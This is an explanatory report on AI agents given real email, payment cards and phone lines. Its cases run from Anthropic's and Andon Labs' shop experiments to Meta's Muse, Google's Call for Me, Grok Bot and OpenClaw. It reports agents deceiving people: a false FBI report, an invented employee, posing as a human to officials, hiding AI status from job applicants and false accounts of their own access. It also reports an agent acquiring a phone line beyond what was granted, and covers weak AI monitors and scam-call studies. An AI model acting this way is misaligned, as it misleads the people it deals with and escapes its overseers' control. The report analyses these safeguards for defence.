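| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Simulated; another AI model wrote the replies | Simulated account with $500 | None |
| Project Vend, phase one, spring 2025 | Went no further than Andon Labs | Andon Labs supplied the goods | Anthropic's staff |
| Later vending machines, including Project Vend's phase two, 2025 | Subject to human review | A person approved purchases | Staff at several companies |
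| Andon Market, 2026 | Real | Corporate card, about $100,000 | Anyone with an email address or a phone |

### Email that went nowhere

For about a month in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. Its email tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the shop when Claudius wrote to request it.

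The lack of working email kept the agent's errors away from outside companies. On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, but it could not email one. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

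Slack and the customers were real, though. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Limits on the agent's email or spending could not have prevented this, because the customers were the ones sending money.

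### The report to the FBI

Many people know of Claudius because it tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI. Accounts differ on where this happened. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* places it in a simulation, before Claudius started work in the office. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* places it in the live shop and says the team monitoring outgoing messages held the email back.

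It happened in simulation. The email appears, under the same capitalised subject line, in a log published by Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, a test named after its simulated vending machine. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson are Andon Labs' founders. The agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its run went wrong as follows:

1. It ordered stock and assumed that the goods had arrived on the expected date. They had not, so it could not fill the machine.
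2. It believed that ten days without sales counted as failure, and announced that it was closing the business. The actual rule was that a run ended if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.
3. The simulation continued to charge the fee of $2 a day, and the agent took this for theft.
4. It addressed a report of "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and refused to go on running the machine. By its own count it had lost $24.

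CBS News slightly understates what happened by calling the email a draft, since the agent did use its "send" tool. The tool wasn't connected to the outside world, so nobody needed to intercept the email. BGR may have confused the simulation with the later vending machines, where people did review email.

In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money without delivering, although the goods had arrived. It demanded $30,926.50 and gave the supplier one second to pay. Developers have since replaced both models, but the danger does not depend on a weak model or an attacker. Each agent used a permitted tool to act on a false belief. With real email, one would have filed a false crime report and the other would have threatened an innocent company, without spending any of its budget. The first could have filed its report without email if it had access to a public web form,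 which is how the Philadelphia police tip was sent.

### Screened email and a human buyer

A business with real suppliers needs to send real email. By August 2025 Andon Labs ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a compromise in which a person could stop a message before it was sent. When a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms, the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. The email failed human review and was not sent.

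A person also had to make the final purchase. The agents saw only Slack users' display names, so some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Meta's assistant had the same weakness, but in this case it did little damage because nobody placed the order.

Andon Labs' staff could not read everything the agents produced, including their messages to each other, so the company added AI models to watch for misconduct. Each model checks only a short stretch of messages and often cannot verify whether an agent's claims are true. A person who reads a single outgoing email has much the same problem, so screening is better at catching absurd messages than plausible false ones.

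The agents also gave unreliable accounts of their own access. One running GPT-5 told staff that it logged into Andon Labs' corporate Amazon account with saved credentials and filled a cart for a person to approve. When pressed for details, it named a tool and listed its inputs, but Andon Labs says no such tool existed. To find out what an agent can reach, an owner should therefore check the credentials and the software that holds them rather than ask the agent.

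### A CEO made of the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on phase two, in which Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then on Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what each item had cost, use a web browser and create links for customers to pay in advance. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for goods itself, so that it would have to check with a person before buying.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a manager, a CEO agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop money. It granted roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused the rest, more than a hundred. Anthropic concludes that the shop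 may have become profitable despite Cash.

The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Software can force one agent to ask another for permission, but the answer is still a model's judgment, and whatever persuades the first agent may persuade the second. Anthropic had more success with a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

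The Wall Street Journal's newsroom then tested Claudius. FlowingData (2025) quotes an account of the test, in which a journalist accused Claudius of breaking a plainly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. All prices dropped to zero. At Anthropic, Cash had forbidden margins below 50%, but only in a message to Claudius. Checkout software that refused any price below cost would have stopped the giveaway regardless of what Claudius had been told.

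### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna also has access to email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy.

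Luna used this access much as a human manager would. Antipov recounts that it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed the applicants itself. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes on Google Meet and that Luna did most of the talking. Luna offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed and eventually hired two.

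Some applicants may not have known they were talking to an AI. Good Morning America quotes Andon Labs' statement that Luna disclosed being an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it." When one candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna said it left this out of the job listing because mentioning it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The shop's website openly calls Luna an AI, so Luna was more open with customers than with applicants, who had more at stake.

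A telephony key doesn't control what the agent says. A reviewer can check an email before it is sent, but can't check what an agent says on a live call before the other person hears it. The same is true of consumer products that phone businesses. Disclosure that the caller is an AI is one of the few parts of a call that ordinary software can guarantee, by playing a fixed announcement before the model speaks. Andon Labs let its agent, Luna, decide whether to disclose this because it wanted to see what the agent would do.

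Luna also made false statements. RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that Luna wrongly claimed the shop sold tea. Luna also told Sherwood News "I own and operate Andon Market", although Andon Labs holds the lease and provided the money. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) accuses Luna of lying about its actions, but that entry is an AI-generated summary, and Andon Labs finds it hard to tell an agent's deception from forgetfulness. The claim about tea may have been an ordinary mistake, but it would still mislead customers.

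Some of the worst mistakes involved no forbidden action. SFist (2026) reports that Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day and later left the shop short of staff on busy weekends. A scope can permit an agent to write the staff schedule but cannot ensure that it does. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. A list of permitted countries would have prevented this, but only if someone had foreseen the need for one.

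### Mona's café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, run by another agent, Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the café's first orders, which included 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A budget is enough to limit the cost of such mistakes.

Mona's dealings with officials were more serious. In an application for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because, according to Observer, it expected officials to give a human priority. It also applied to the Swedish police for permission for outdoor seating. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of Willison's post, says that this application included a sketch Mona had invented of a street it had never seen. Unlike the simulated agent's letter to law enforcement, which reached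 nobody, Mona's application went to real police officers who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

A barista told AFP that Mona messaged him throughout the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. The staff had agreed to work for an AI, but not necessarily under these conditions. A spending limit on Mona's card would not restrict purchases that employees made with their own money. In effect, Mona could also act through its employees when they felt unable to refuse its requests.

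### Protections that came from Andon Labs

At Andon Market, the workers' main protection is their contract. Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and says, "No one's livelihood depends on an A.I.'s judgment alone". If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. In Stockholm, Mona set the wages, and the barista considers his pay good. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the company would have stepped in if the wages had been too low.

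Andon Labs' role was clearest in August 2026, when Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and according to Stan, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports instead that Luna itself informed the employee and the rest of the staff. In both accounts, the company prompted the decision.

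The good treatment of Luna's staff did not come from narrow permissions, so it is poor evidence of how safe Luna's access was. Another business could give an agent the same email account, phone line and card without guaranteeing workers' pay or having anyone review dismissals.

Job applicants had less protection than employees. The founders say they observed the hiring without intervening, even when Luna rejected candidates they thought suitable. Painters, suppliers and licensing officials also dealt with the agents without the protection of an employment contract.

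### How a payment card can be scoped

When an agent pays online, it gives the seller a card number. The seller's bank sends the card's issuer a request that states the amount and identifies the merchant and its type of business. The issuer approves or declines the request within seconds. Many issuers let a company create a separate card number for an agent and attach conditions to it:

- A cap limits the size of one payment, or the total for a day or a month.
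- A merchant restriction makes the number work only at a named seller, or only at sellers of a certain kind.
- A single-use number stops working after its first payment, so neither a thief nor the agent's next task can use it again.

These limits are enforced, and they work best in combination. If an agent can create its own single-use card numbers, it can spend $2,000 using ten numbers capped at $200 each, so the account behind them also needs a cap.

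The issuer generally sees the merchant and the amount but not the contents of the order, so an agent with a card restricted to Amazon can buy candles or laptops. No card setting would have kept Mona from ordering eggs from an approved grocer. Merchant restrictions are better suited to Dana's assistant, which can pay one known plumber, than to Luna, which had to find painters and suppliers that nobody could have listed beforehand. Single-use card numbers are awkward for subscriptions and for sellers that charge separately for each part of an order.

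SFist describes Luna's $100,000 cap as one of the parameters that Andon Labs set, and does not mention a limit on the card. If the card issuer would have approved more spending, the cap was only an instruction to Luna.

The same distinction mattered when an employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Barmann reports that Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Luna had only sent a message, and the card still worked. To enforce its decision, Luna would have needed to be able to cancel the card or issue a new number for each purchase.

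### Promises do not pass through the card

A spending cap limits what an agent can spend through its card, but not what it can promise customers. In 2025, one of Andon Labs' vending agents declared a "Happy Hour", selling everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It then agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, even though the agent had bought nothing. The agent later asked the company for guidance and cancelled Happy Hour orders. This was easy because the customers were colleagues who had been playing along, but a customer who had made plans around an order would have had more reason to object.

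Some promises have no fixed cost. In phase two of Project Vend, an engineer offered to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop covering any rise in price. If the January price per pound is p dollars, and p is above 0.65, the shop owes

400 × (p − 0.65)

At $1.15 a pound this comes to $200, and there is no maximum. A card with a $50 cap would not have blocked the contract, because the agents would have signed it without paying anything. A colleague stopped it by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

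After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius also offered that employee a job as a security officer, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In each of these cases, the agent needed only permission to send messages.

Andon Labs itself signed the lease for Andon Market, the store's largest commitment. Three years' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's entire budget. A company can likewise reserve other contracts for people, and its software can cap the discounts and credits that an agent issues. Even with both measures, an agent could still tell a supplier on the phone that an order is confirmed.

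## Meta's Muse and other agents that phone businesses

Luna phoned painters in an experiment that Andon Labs supervised. Meta sells a similar ability to the public through Muse, a personal AI agent it released in September 2026. Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser and whichever services the user connects. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta first tested phone calls with selected users, then opened the feature to all paying US subscribers on 12 November. For at least $20 a month, Muse will phone restaurants, insurers and cable companies to book a table or deal with customer service, according to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026).

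### From a request to a ringing phone

Suppose a user asks for a table for two at seven. A typical call goes through these steps:

1. The agent's model picks the business, finds its number and decides what to tell the person who answers. Muse does all of this itself, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. The model then proposes the call. Ordinary software can refuse it here or show it to the user for approval.
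2. The software sends the number to a telephony API, along with a key. The provider can refuse because of the destination, the number of calls already in progress or an empty balance.
3. The provider passes the call to the phone network, which rings the business and shows it a caller number.
4. When someone answers, a speech system handles the conversation. Some systems turn speech into text, have a language model write a reply and read it aloud. Others use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound.
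5. During the call, the model can issue commands, for instance to press a key in a menu, transfer the call or hang up.
6. Afterwards the software stores whatever record it keeps and sends the user a summary.

Vodia, which makes office phone systems, describes a setup of this kind with the voice model behind Grok, xAI's chatbot. The sound travels over one connection and the commands over another, and an identifier ties both to the same call. Software can therefore check a command, such as a transfer to an unlisted number, without interrupting the conversation. The speech is harder to check because a filter that held back each sentence would cause noticeable pauses.

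Google's Call for Me launched on 24 September. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) explains that it places calls through the user's own phone and mobile plan. There is therefore no telephony key to limit or steal, and the business sees the user's number. Grok Bot, an agent available to X subscribers and Cursor customers, gained the same option on 4 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Grok Bot Receives New Features* (2026). Calling from the user's number is convenient when a restaurant calls back or looks up a booking by number, but it also gives the agent whatever proof of identity the number provides.

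### Who gets called, and who approves

Call for Me, which uses Google's assistant Gemini, has the strictest published rules of these services. Before each call, Gemini shows the user the task, the number and the information it will share, and the user must tap a button to start. Gemini then tells the business that it is an AI assistant, names the user and says that it is recording. The user can read a live transcript, listen in or take over. Gemini cannot complete payments or share passwords, card details or health information. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) adds that it cannot call on behalf of a business, a government agency or the police.

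Grok Bot may call private individuals as well as businesses. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* allow calls only to people who have consented to them, and make the customer responsible for obtaining that consent. The terms don't provide for checking consent before a call, so this limit depends on the customer's honesty. Customers also agree to receive calls that Grok Bot makes for other users, so a large group of people have consented, whether or not they read the terms.

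| | Muse | Call for Me | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it may call | US businesses | US businesses | US businesses, and individuals who have agreed |
| User's approval | Depends on the user's settings | Before every call | Before accepting final terms, in one reported call |
| Disclosure | Missing from one published sample call | AI, the user's name and the recording | A virtual assistant calling for the customer |
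| Record for the user | Transcript and summary | Transcript, recording and summary | Live transcript and summary |

CALL-E, from the company AI Rudder, adds calling to other companies' agents, including ChatGPT and Muse. Its press release, Thailand Business News' *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), promises that CALL-E asks the user before every call and reports back with proof of what the other side agreed to. Its approval policy is therefore close to Google's. Genspark's calling agent has much wider reach, with advertised calls to businesses or individuals in more than 40 countries.

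Muse's rules are harder to establish. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user, and permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need the user's approval, but does not mention phone calls. Da Costa's *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses* notes that Meta had not publicly documented all of the calling feature's limits at the November launch.

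The word "business" is also loose. Da Costa lists enquiries to the DMV, the state office that handles driving licences, among the calls Muse is meant to make. A user who reads "businesses only" might not expect an agent to call a government office, even though such a call may be sensible.

Google asks for approval at the right moment for users to catch a misunderstood task. The approval screen is less useful against a wrong number, because few people know the numbers of the businesses they call. If the agent took the number from a fraudulent web page, the screen would show the correct business name beside the wrong number. Software that compares the number with a verified business listing would catch this error more reliably.

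*Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs that Google is preparing to let Gemini call the user's friends and family as well as businesses, to pass on information or ask questions and report the answers. A friend who sees a familiar number will probably trust the call more than a shop would.

### A second key

Meta limits Muse's built-in calling feature to US businesses, but a user can also give Muse a key from Bland, a company that sells phone calling to AI agents. According to Bland's *Meta Muse*, the user enters the key in a secure prompt from Muse, which stores it as a credential and can then place calls through Bland's API.

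Bland's phone plan for agents covers numbers in the United States and Canada, including those of private individuals. One of Bland's sample instructions gives Muse a number to call and tells it to "introduce yourself as my assistant", and a listener could take "assistant" to mean a person. With both routes available, Muse can call anyone that either one allows. This is another gap between a credential and an agent's effective authority, although here the user creates it deliberately.

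Sentinel could close some of the gap, since the request to Bland must pass through it and includes the phone number. It would need a rule for phone numbers in requests to Bland, and another for each similar provider. Users can make Muse ask before calls and texts, but under Bland's instructions, those who want this have to set it up themselves. Muse can also remember a permission for future actions, so one careless approval may cover later calls.

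### An email address for the agent

After an agent phones a restaurant, the confirmation usually arrives by email. Muse can read a user's inbox if the user connects it, and the user can choose whether Muse may also send email. But an inbox contains years of private correspondence and receives the password reset links for most of the user's other accounts.

Meta now offers an alternative, a separate email address for Muse, which Bell describes alongside the calling feature. Muse can give this address to the restaurant and read the reply there. It cannot read the user's own mail, so an instruction injected into a message to Muse can expose far less. Recipients can also see that the address is not the user's, so they are less likely to mistake the agent's promises for the user's own.

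The arrangement works only while the new mailbox holds little that is sensitive. If the user forwards old mail to it, or Muse uses it to open accounts, it gradually fills with private data, and anyone with access to it can reset those accounts' passwords. For tasks that depend on past correspondence, such as disputing last year's bill, someone still has to give Muse the relevant messages.

### Limits at the telephony provider

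A deployer that builds its own calling agent can set limits in its account with the telephony provider. These limits apply even if the agent's software fails, provided the agent cannot change the account's settings. Large providers commonly offer several kinds of limits.

A restricted API key permits only some operations. An agent that books tables needs to place calls, but not to buy numbers, download old recordings or read incoming texts, some of which may contain login codes. An unrestricted key may permit all of these.

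A subaccount separates the agent's numbers, call records and keys from the rest of the company's. If the agent misbehaves, the owner can suspend the subaccount without cutting off the switchboard. A subaccount may still draw on the main account's balance, so it does not necessarily limit spending. Similarly, when Muse sets itself up with Bland with the user's approval, it receives a key for a newly created organisation that belongs to the user. A company that pasted in an existing key instead might expose whatever else that key gives access to.

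Country permissions restrict an agent's calls to a list of allowed destinations. They are well worth setting, because an agent that books dinners in Chicago has no reason to call a satellite phone. But a rule that allows every +1 number permits calls to Canada and much of the Caribbean as well as the United States, and calls to some Caribbean islands cost far more.

Rate limits cap the number of calls an agent can start per minute, and concurrency limits cap the number it can have in progress at once. Bland's consumer plan allows one call at a time, 60 minutes per outgoing call, and 100 texts a day. Google limits daily calls but has not disclosed the number, according to Finance.ua's *Google розширює Gemini для дзвінків до магазинів і ресторанів*.

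A spending alert notifies the owner that the account has passed a set amount. It does not stop further calls unless the owner has connected it to something that blocks them, such as a program that suspends the subaccount. A prepaid balance without automatic top-up does cap spending. Users who connect Muse to Bland without paying get $2 of credit.

### Emergency and premium-rate numbers

Call for Me cannot call emergency services, and Grok Bot's terms forbid such calls and warn that the service cannot reach those lines. An agent that misread a situation could occupy a dispatcher while someone else waited. It may also be unable to say where its user is. The restriction also prevents an agent from calling for help in a real emergency, so an agent that hears of one should immediately tell the user to dial.

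Gemini also has an older feature that dials contacts, businesses and other numbers through the phone's calling app. In *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, Google tells users not to use it for emergencies. This is advice to the user, whereas Google describes Call for Me as unable to make emergency calls.

A deny list containing only 911 would still let an agent call police stations, hospitals and fire departments on their ordinary numbers. A list of permitted businesses would block those numbers unless somebody had added them.

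Calls to premium-rate numbers cost extra, and part of the money goes to whoever runs the line, so someone who persuaded an agent to call their own number would profit from every minute. In the United States, many of these numbers start with 900, which a provider can block, but expensive foreign numbers can look ordinary. Grok Bot's terms do not mention premium-rate numbers, but they make the customer responsible for charges and let the provider block numbers and regions. Call for Me uses the customer's mobile plan at the carrier's normal rates, so the customer's best protection may be to ask the carrier to block premium numbers.

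### The worst hour

The damage a calling agent could do in an hour before anyone noticed depends on how many people it could disturb and how much it could spend. It would disturb the most people by making very short calls, but it would spend the most by keeping every line open at the highest price.

If an account allows c calls at once at a price of p dollars a minute, the most it can spend in an hour is

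60 × c × p

If there is no limit on simultaneous calls but the account can start only r calls a minute, the worst case is that every call lasts until the hour ends. The first runs for 60 minutes and the last for almost none, so the average is 30 and the cost is

r × 60 × 30 × p

The table compares an account that has the call limits of Bland's consumer plan with an invented business account whose owner has configured very little. Both use assumed prices, billed per second.

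| | Consumer plan | Open business account |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in progress at once | 1 | No limit |
| New calls | One after another | 60 a minute |
| Destinations | US and Canada, at $0.10 a minute | Anywhere, at up to $2 a minute |
| Most calls in an hour, at 30 seconds each | 120 | 3,600 |
| Highest cost of an hour's calling | $6 | $216,000 |

A real provider would probably suspend the second account long before its bill reached six figures, but an alert still helps little when nothing limits the number of open lines. Under these assumptions, the cost after t minutes is 60t² dollars, so an alert set at $100 goes off after about 80 seconds. If the owner responds half an hour after the alert, the bill has already reached about $59,000.

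A prepaid balance of $50 caps the owner's loss but does much less to protect the people who answer the calls. At ten cents a minute, it pays for 500 minutes, or 1,000 half-minute calls to strangers, which the second account could make in 17 minutes. Protecting the people who answer requires a limit on the number of calls as well as on spending.

The consumer plan would allow all 120 calls to go to the same small restaurant. A limit of two calls a day to any one number would prevent this and rarely block a legitimate errand. Google's approval step has a similar effect because the user must tap to approve each call Gemini makes.

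### What the agent says and agrees to

Suppose the agent calls the right number, once, within its budget. None of these limits controls what it tells the person who answers.

The most reliable way to keep a fact out of a call is to withhold it from the model that speaks. Meta stores passwords and payment details where Muse can use them without seeing them, so Muse could not read a stored card number to a clerk who asked for it. It could still repeat a card number that the user had typed into the chat. Google's approval screen suggests a stricter design, in which the speaking model would receive only the details on the screen, because a model that also had the user's calendar and mail might mention anything in them.

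An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In a sample call that Bell describes, Muse did not say that it was an AI. In Google's example, which appears in Droid Life's *Your Pixel 11 and Gemini are Going to Make Calls for You* (2026), Gemini opens by introducing itself as an AI assistant calling on behalf of "Kristine M." Cursor's terms require a disclosure on every Grok Bot call and forbid customers from changing it. Some laws also govern AI voices and disclosure.

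Commitments are the harder problem. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) describes a call that a bot made to the cable company Comcast for Peter Yang, who makes online videos. The bot worked through the phone menu, turned down three offers of extra services and used a competitor's price as leverage. It cut Yang's bill from $84 to $45 a month on a faster plan. The call took about 25 minutes, and the bot paused for Yang's approval before accepting the final terms.

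That pause came at a better moment than Google's approval because Yang could see the actual offer, whereas before the call he could have approved only the attempt. It is unclear whether software forced the bot to stop or the model chose to. When an agent pays by card, the payment is a separate request that software can hold. On the phone, saying "yes" may complete the deal, and no command passes through the control connection for software to hold. Cursor's terms describe approval controls as aids that may not prevent every unauthorised action, and make the customer responsible for any commitments.

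A firmer arrangement would let the agent negotiate but never accept an offer. The agent would ask the company to send the offer in writing, and the user would accept it there. Adding this step to every call would be excessive for a pizza order, where a mistake costs a few dollars, but it seems well worth the trouble for a two-year contract. The user could also catch mishearings by reading the written offer, whereas the agent's own summary would repeat them. For example, Gemini reports after the pizza call that the restaurant added one more pizza to the order. If the employee had said something else, the user would find out from the recording or when the order arrived.

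The services differ in the records they keep of calls, which can help settle what happened. A recording preserves what both sides said, whereas a transcript is reliable only if the software transcribed the call correctly. However, a recording also leaves the voice of the person who answered on a stranger's phone.

### Scam calls

Approval screens and spending caps protect well-intentioned users, but a fraudster who deploys a calling agent would switch them off.

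A 2024 experiment gives a rough idea of what such an agent could do. For *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang connected a voice agent built on GPT-4o to a browser and had it attempt common frauds, such as obtaining a login or moving money out of a bank account. The agent succeeded in roughly a third of its attempts, at an average cost of less than a dollar. The researchers played the victims and went along with the caller, so the result measures whether the agent could carry out the steps of a fraud and is little evidence of how many people would believe it.

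*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks*, by Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, tested whether people would reveal information they were supposed to protect to an automated caller. About half of the 240 volunteers did, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned. The volunteers knew they were in a study and had no savings at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Both experiments used models that developers have long since replaced, and current agents are much better at long tasks.

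These prices deter almost nobody from calling. Cursor's terms prohibit fraud and impersonation, but they won't stop a criminal. Effective limits have to come from the provider, which can verify who opens an account, restrict new accounts to a few calls a day and cut off numbers that people report. These limits also inconvenience honest new users, though a cap of ten calls would hardly affect someone booking a haircut.

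### The people who answer

Many callers used to give up rather than spend their own time on hold, but an agent can wait all afternoon. Teslarati reported that another Grok Bot user recovered a $100 gift card from Verizon after a 51-minute call. The call was well worth it for the user, but it took up an employee's time whenever the agent was not on hold.

In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Tom Loosemore (2026), who advises organisations on their services, expects personal agents to increase demand on phone lines enormously, but he gives no estimate. Da Costa reports that Muse had more than 10 million users in October. If one in a hundred of them had Muse make one call a week, and each call took ten minutes of an employee's time, the calls would take about 16,700 staff hours a week, the full-time work of more than 400 people. That is a small amount across the whole country, but it would be more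 significant for the few cable companies and insurers that many people dislike phoning. Use may also stay low for some time. Genspark reports 180,000 users of its calling agent but no more than 800 calls a day.

No limit on a single agent prevents this, because each call may be reasonable on its own. Businesses have begun to respond by themselves. Tom's Guide notes that many hang up on Muse out of annoyance or fear of spam. One representative refused to cancel a Grok Bot user's subscription once it was clear that an AI was calling. Disclosing that the caller is an AI can therefore make a call fail, which gives the makers of these agents a reason to disclose less.

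Google lets businesses opt out of Call for Me, although Chen says it is not yet clear how this works for all of them. Cursor's terms say only that the provider "may honor opt-out requests". A restaurant that wants no AI calls would have to contact each company separately, and would still get calls from agents that use a general telephony provider. A shared register that every provider had to check before dialling would work better for the restaurant, but it would also shut out callers with good reasons to use an agent, such as people who cannot hear or speak on the phone. Loosemore asks whether services might have to accept calls from an agent as a reasonable adjustment for such customers.

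## OpenClaw: agents that obtained a phone line or lacked one

Muse and Grok Bot can phone people because the companies that run them built in calling. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and each owner decides what it can reach. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it acts without waiting for a prompt and is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. A "heartbeat" loop lets it contact its owner first, according to Hyperight's *OpenClaw’s Proactive AI Agents Are Messaging Humans and Organizing Themselves*.

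In 2026, one OpenClaw owner reported that his agent had acquired a phone line by itself, and another reported that two agents had wanted to call for help but had no line.

### Henry's call

Alex Finn, the founder of the AI content company Creator Buddy, wrote on X in January that his OpenClaw agent, Henry, had called him that morning from an unknown number. NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling* quotes his post. Finn said Henry had obtained a number from the telephony provider Twilio overnight, connected it to ChatGPT's voice API and waited for him to wake up. "He now won't stop calling me," he added. In a video Finn posted, he speaks to the agent by phone and it opens YouTube on his computer.

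Finn didn't say in his post whose Twilio account supplied the number, who paid for it or what he had asked Henry to do beforehand. *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says only that Finn "claimed" the agent had registered the number autonomously. One person who replied to Finn called it "automation + permissions + persistence" and argued that Finn himself had given Henry the tools.

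Much of the evidence supports that reading. Twilio had already published demonstration code for calling people through OpenAI's voice API, which Kamp explains in *How to Make Outgoing Calls with Twilio Voice* (2024). OpenClaw's *Voice Call (plugin)* (2026) shows that the project, then called Clawdbot, had documented its own Twilio calling feature by 13 January. Henry therefore had instructions to follow. In Moonshots' *OpenClaw Explained* (2026), a podcast recorded in late February, Finn said he had not given his agents a bank account or a crypto wallet. If Henry did get the number, it probably used an account, card or key that Finn had already connected.

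Finn also had a reason to tell the story dramatically. By his own count, it drew about 15 million views. He said on This Week in Startups' *Does Clawdbot (OpenClaw) Need Eyes?* (2026) that his YouTube channel had grown from 60,000 to 110,000 subscribers in a month and was earning almost $1,000 a day from advertising. That doesn't show he invented anything. Most likely, Henry assembled the phone line from parts it could already access, and Finn hadn't realised they could be combined that way.

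### Two agents and a sleeping owner

In a 2 October X post reproduced by NDTV, a user called Grok's Therapist, a self-described AI researcher and ethicist, wrote about two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. The agents knew that the user had been ill for several days, but the user went to bed without telling them. At around 11 p.m. one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the user.

According to the researcher, the agents then spent six hours trying to make contact, each sending more than 60 messages. They searched the laptop's files for contact details, found the researcher's home address and looked for a way to reach emergency services, but they could not place calls. One agent's last message ended "I'M SCARED. I LOVE YOU." The Tribune's *60 messages in 6 hours* reports that the researcher has since given the agents calling access.

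This account also rests on the owner's word and on screenshots the owner chose. It is easier to believe than Finn's because OpenClaw agents search files and send messages every day. The emotional wording is not evidence of fear, just as the PocketOS agent's "confession" was not evidence of a motive.

### Routes to a telephone

OpenClaw's current calling feature requires the owner to supply a telephony provider's credentials, a number to call from, and a web address that the provider can reach, according to OpenClaw's *Voice call plugin*. The agent then gets a tool called "voice_call". An owner who never sets this up might reasonably conclude that the agent cannot phone anyone.

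But an agent that can run commands may be able to install the feature or write its own, so the main obstacles are the provider account and the phone number. If the owner has installed the feature without a provider's credentials, the tool's error message lists the missing settings. That list helps the owner fix the setup, but it would equally help an agent looking for a way to call.

| Route | What the agent needs | What would close it |
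|---|---|---|
| Open an account with a provider | Web access and whatever proof the provider demands | A network allow list that omits telephony providers |
| Buy a number | A card, a wallet or an account with credit | A card restricted to named sellers, or approval of each purchase |
| Use a stored key | A provider's key in a file it can read | A broker that holds the key |
| Ask another service to call | A login to a calling agent such as Bland's | Removing that login |

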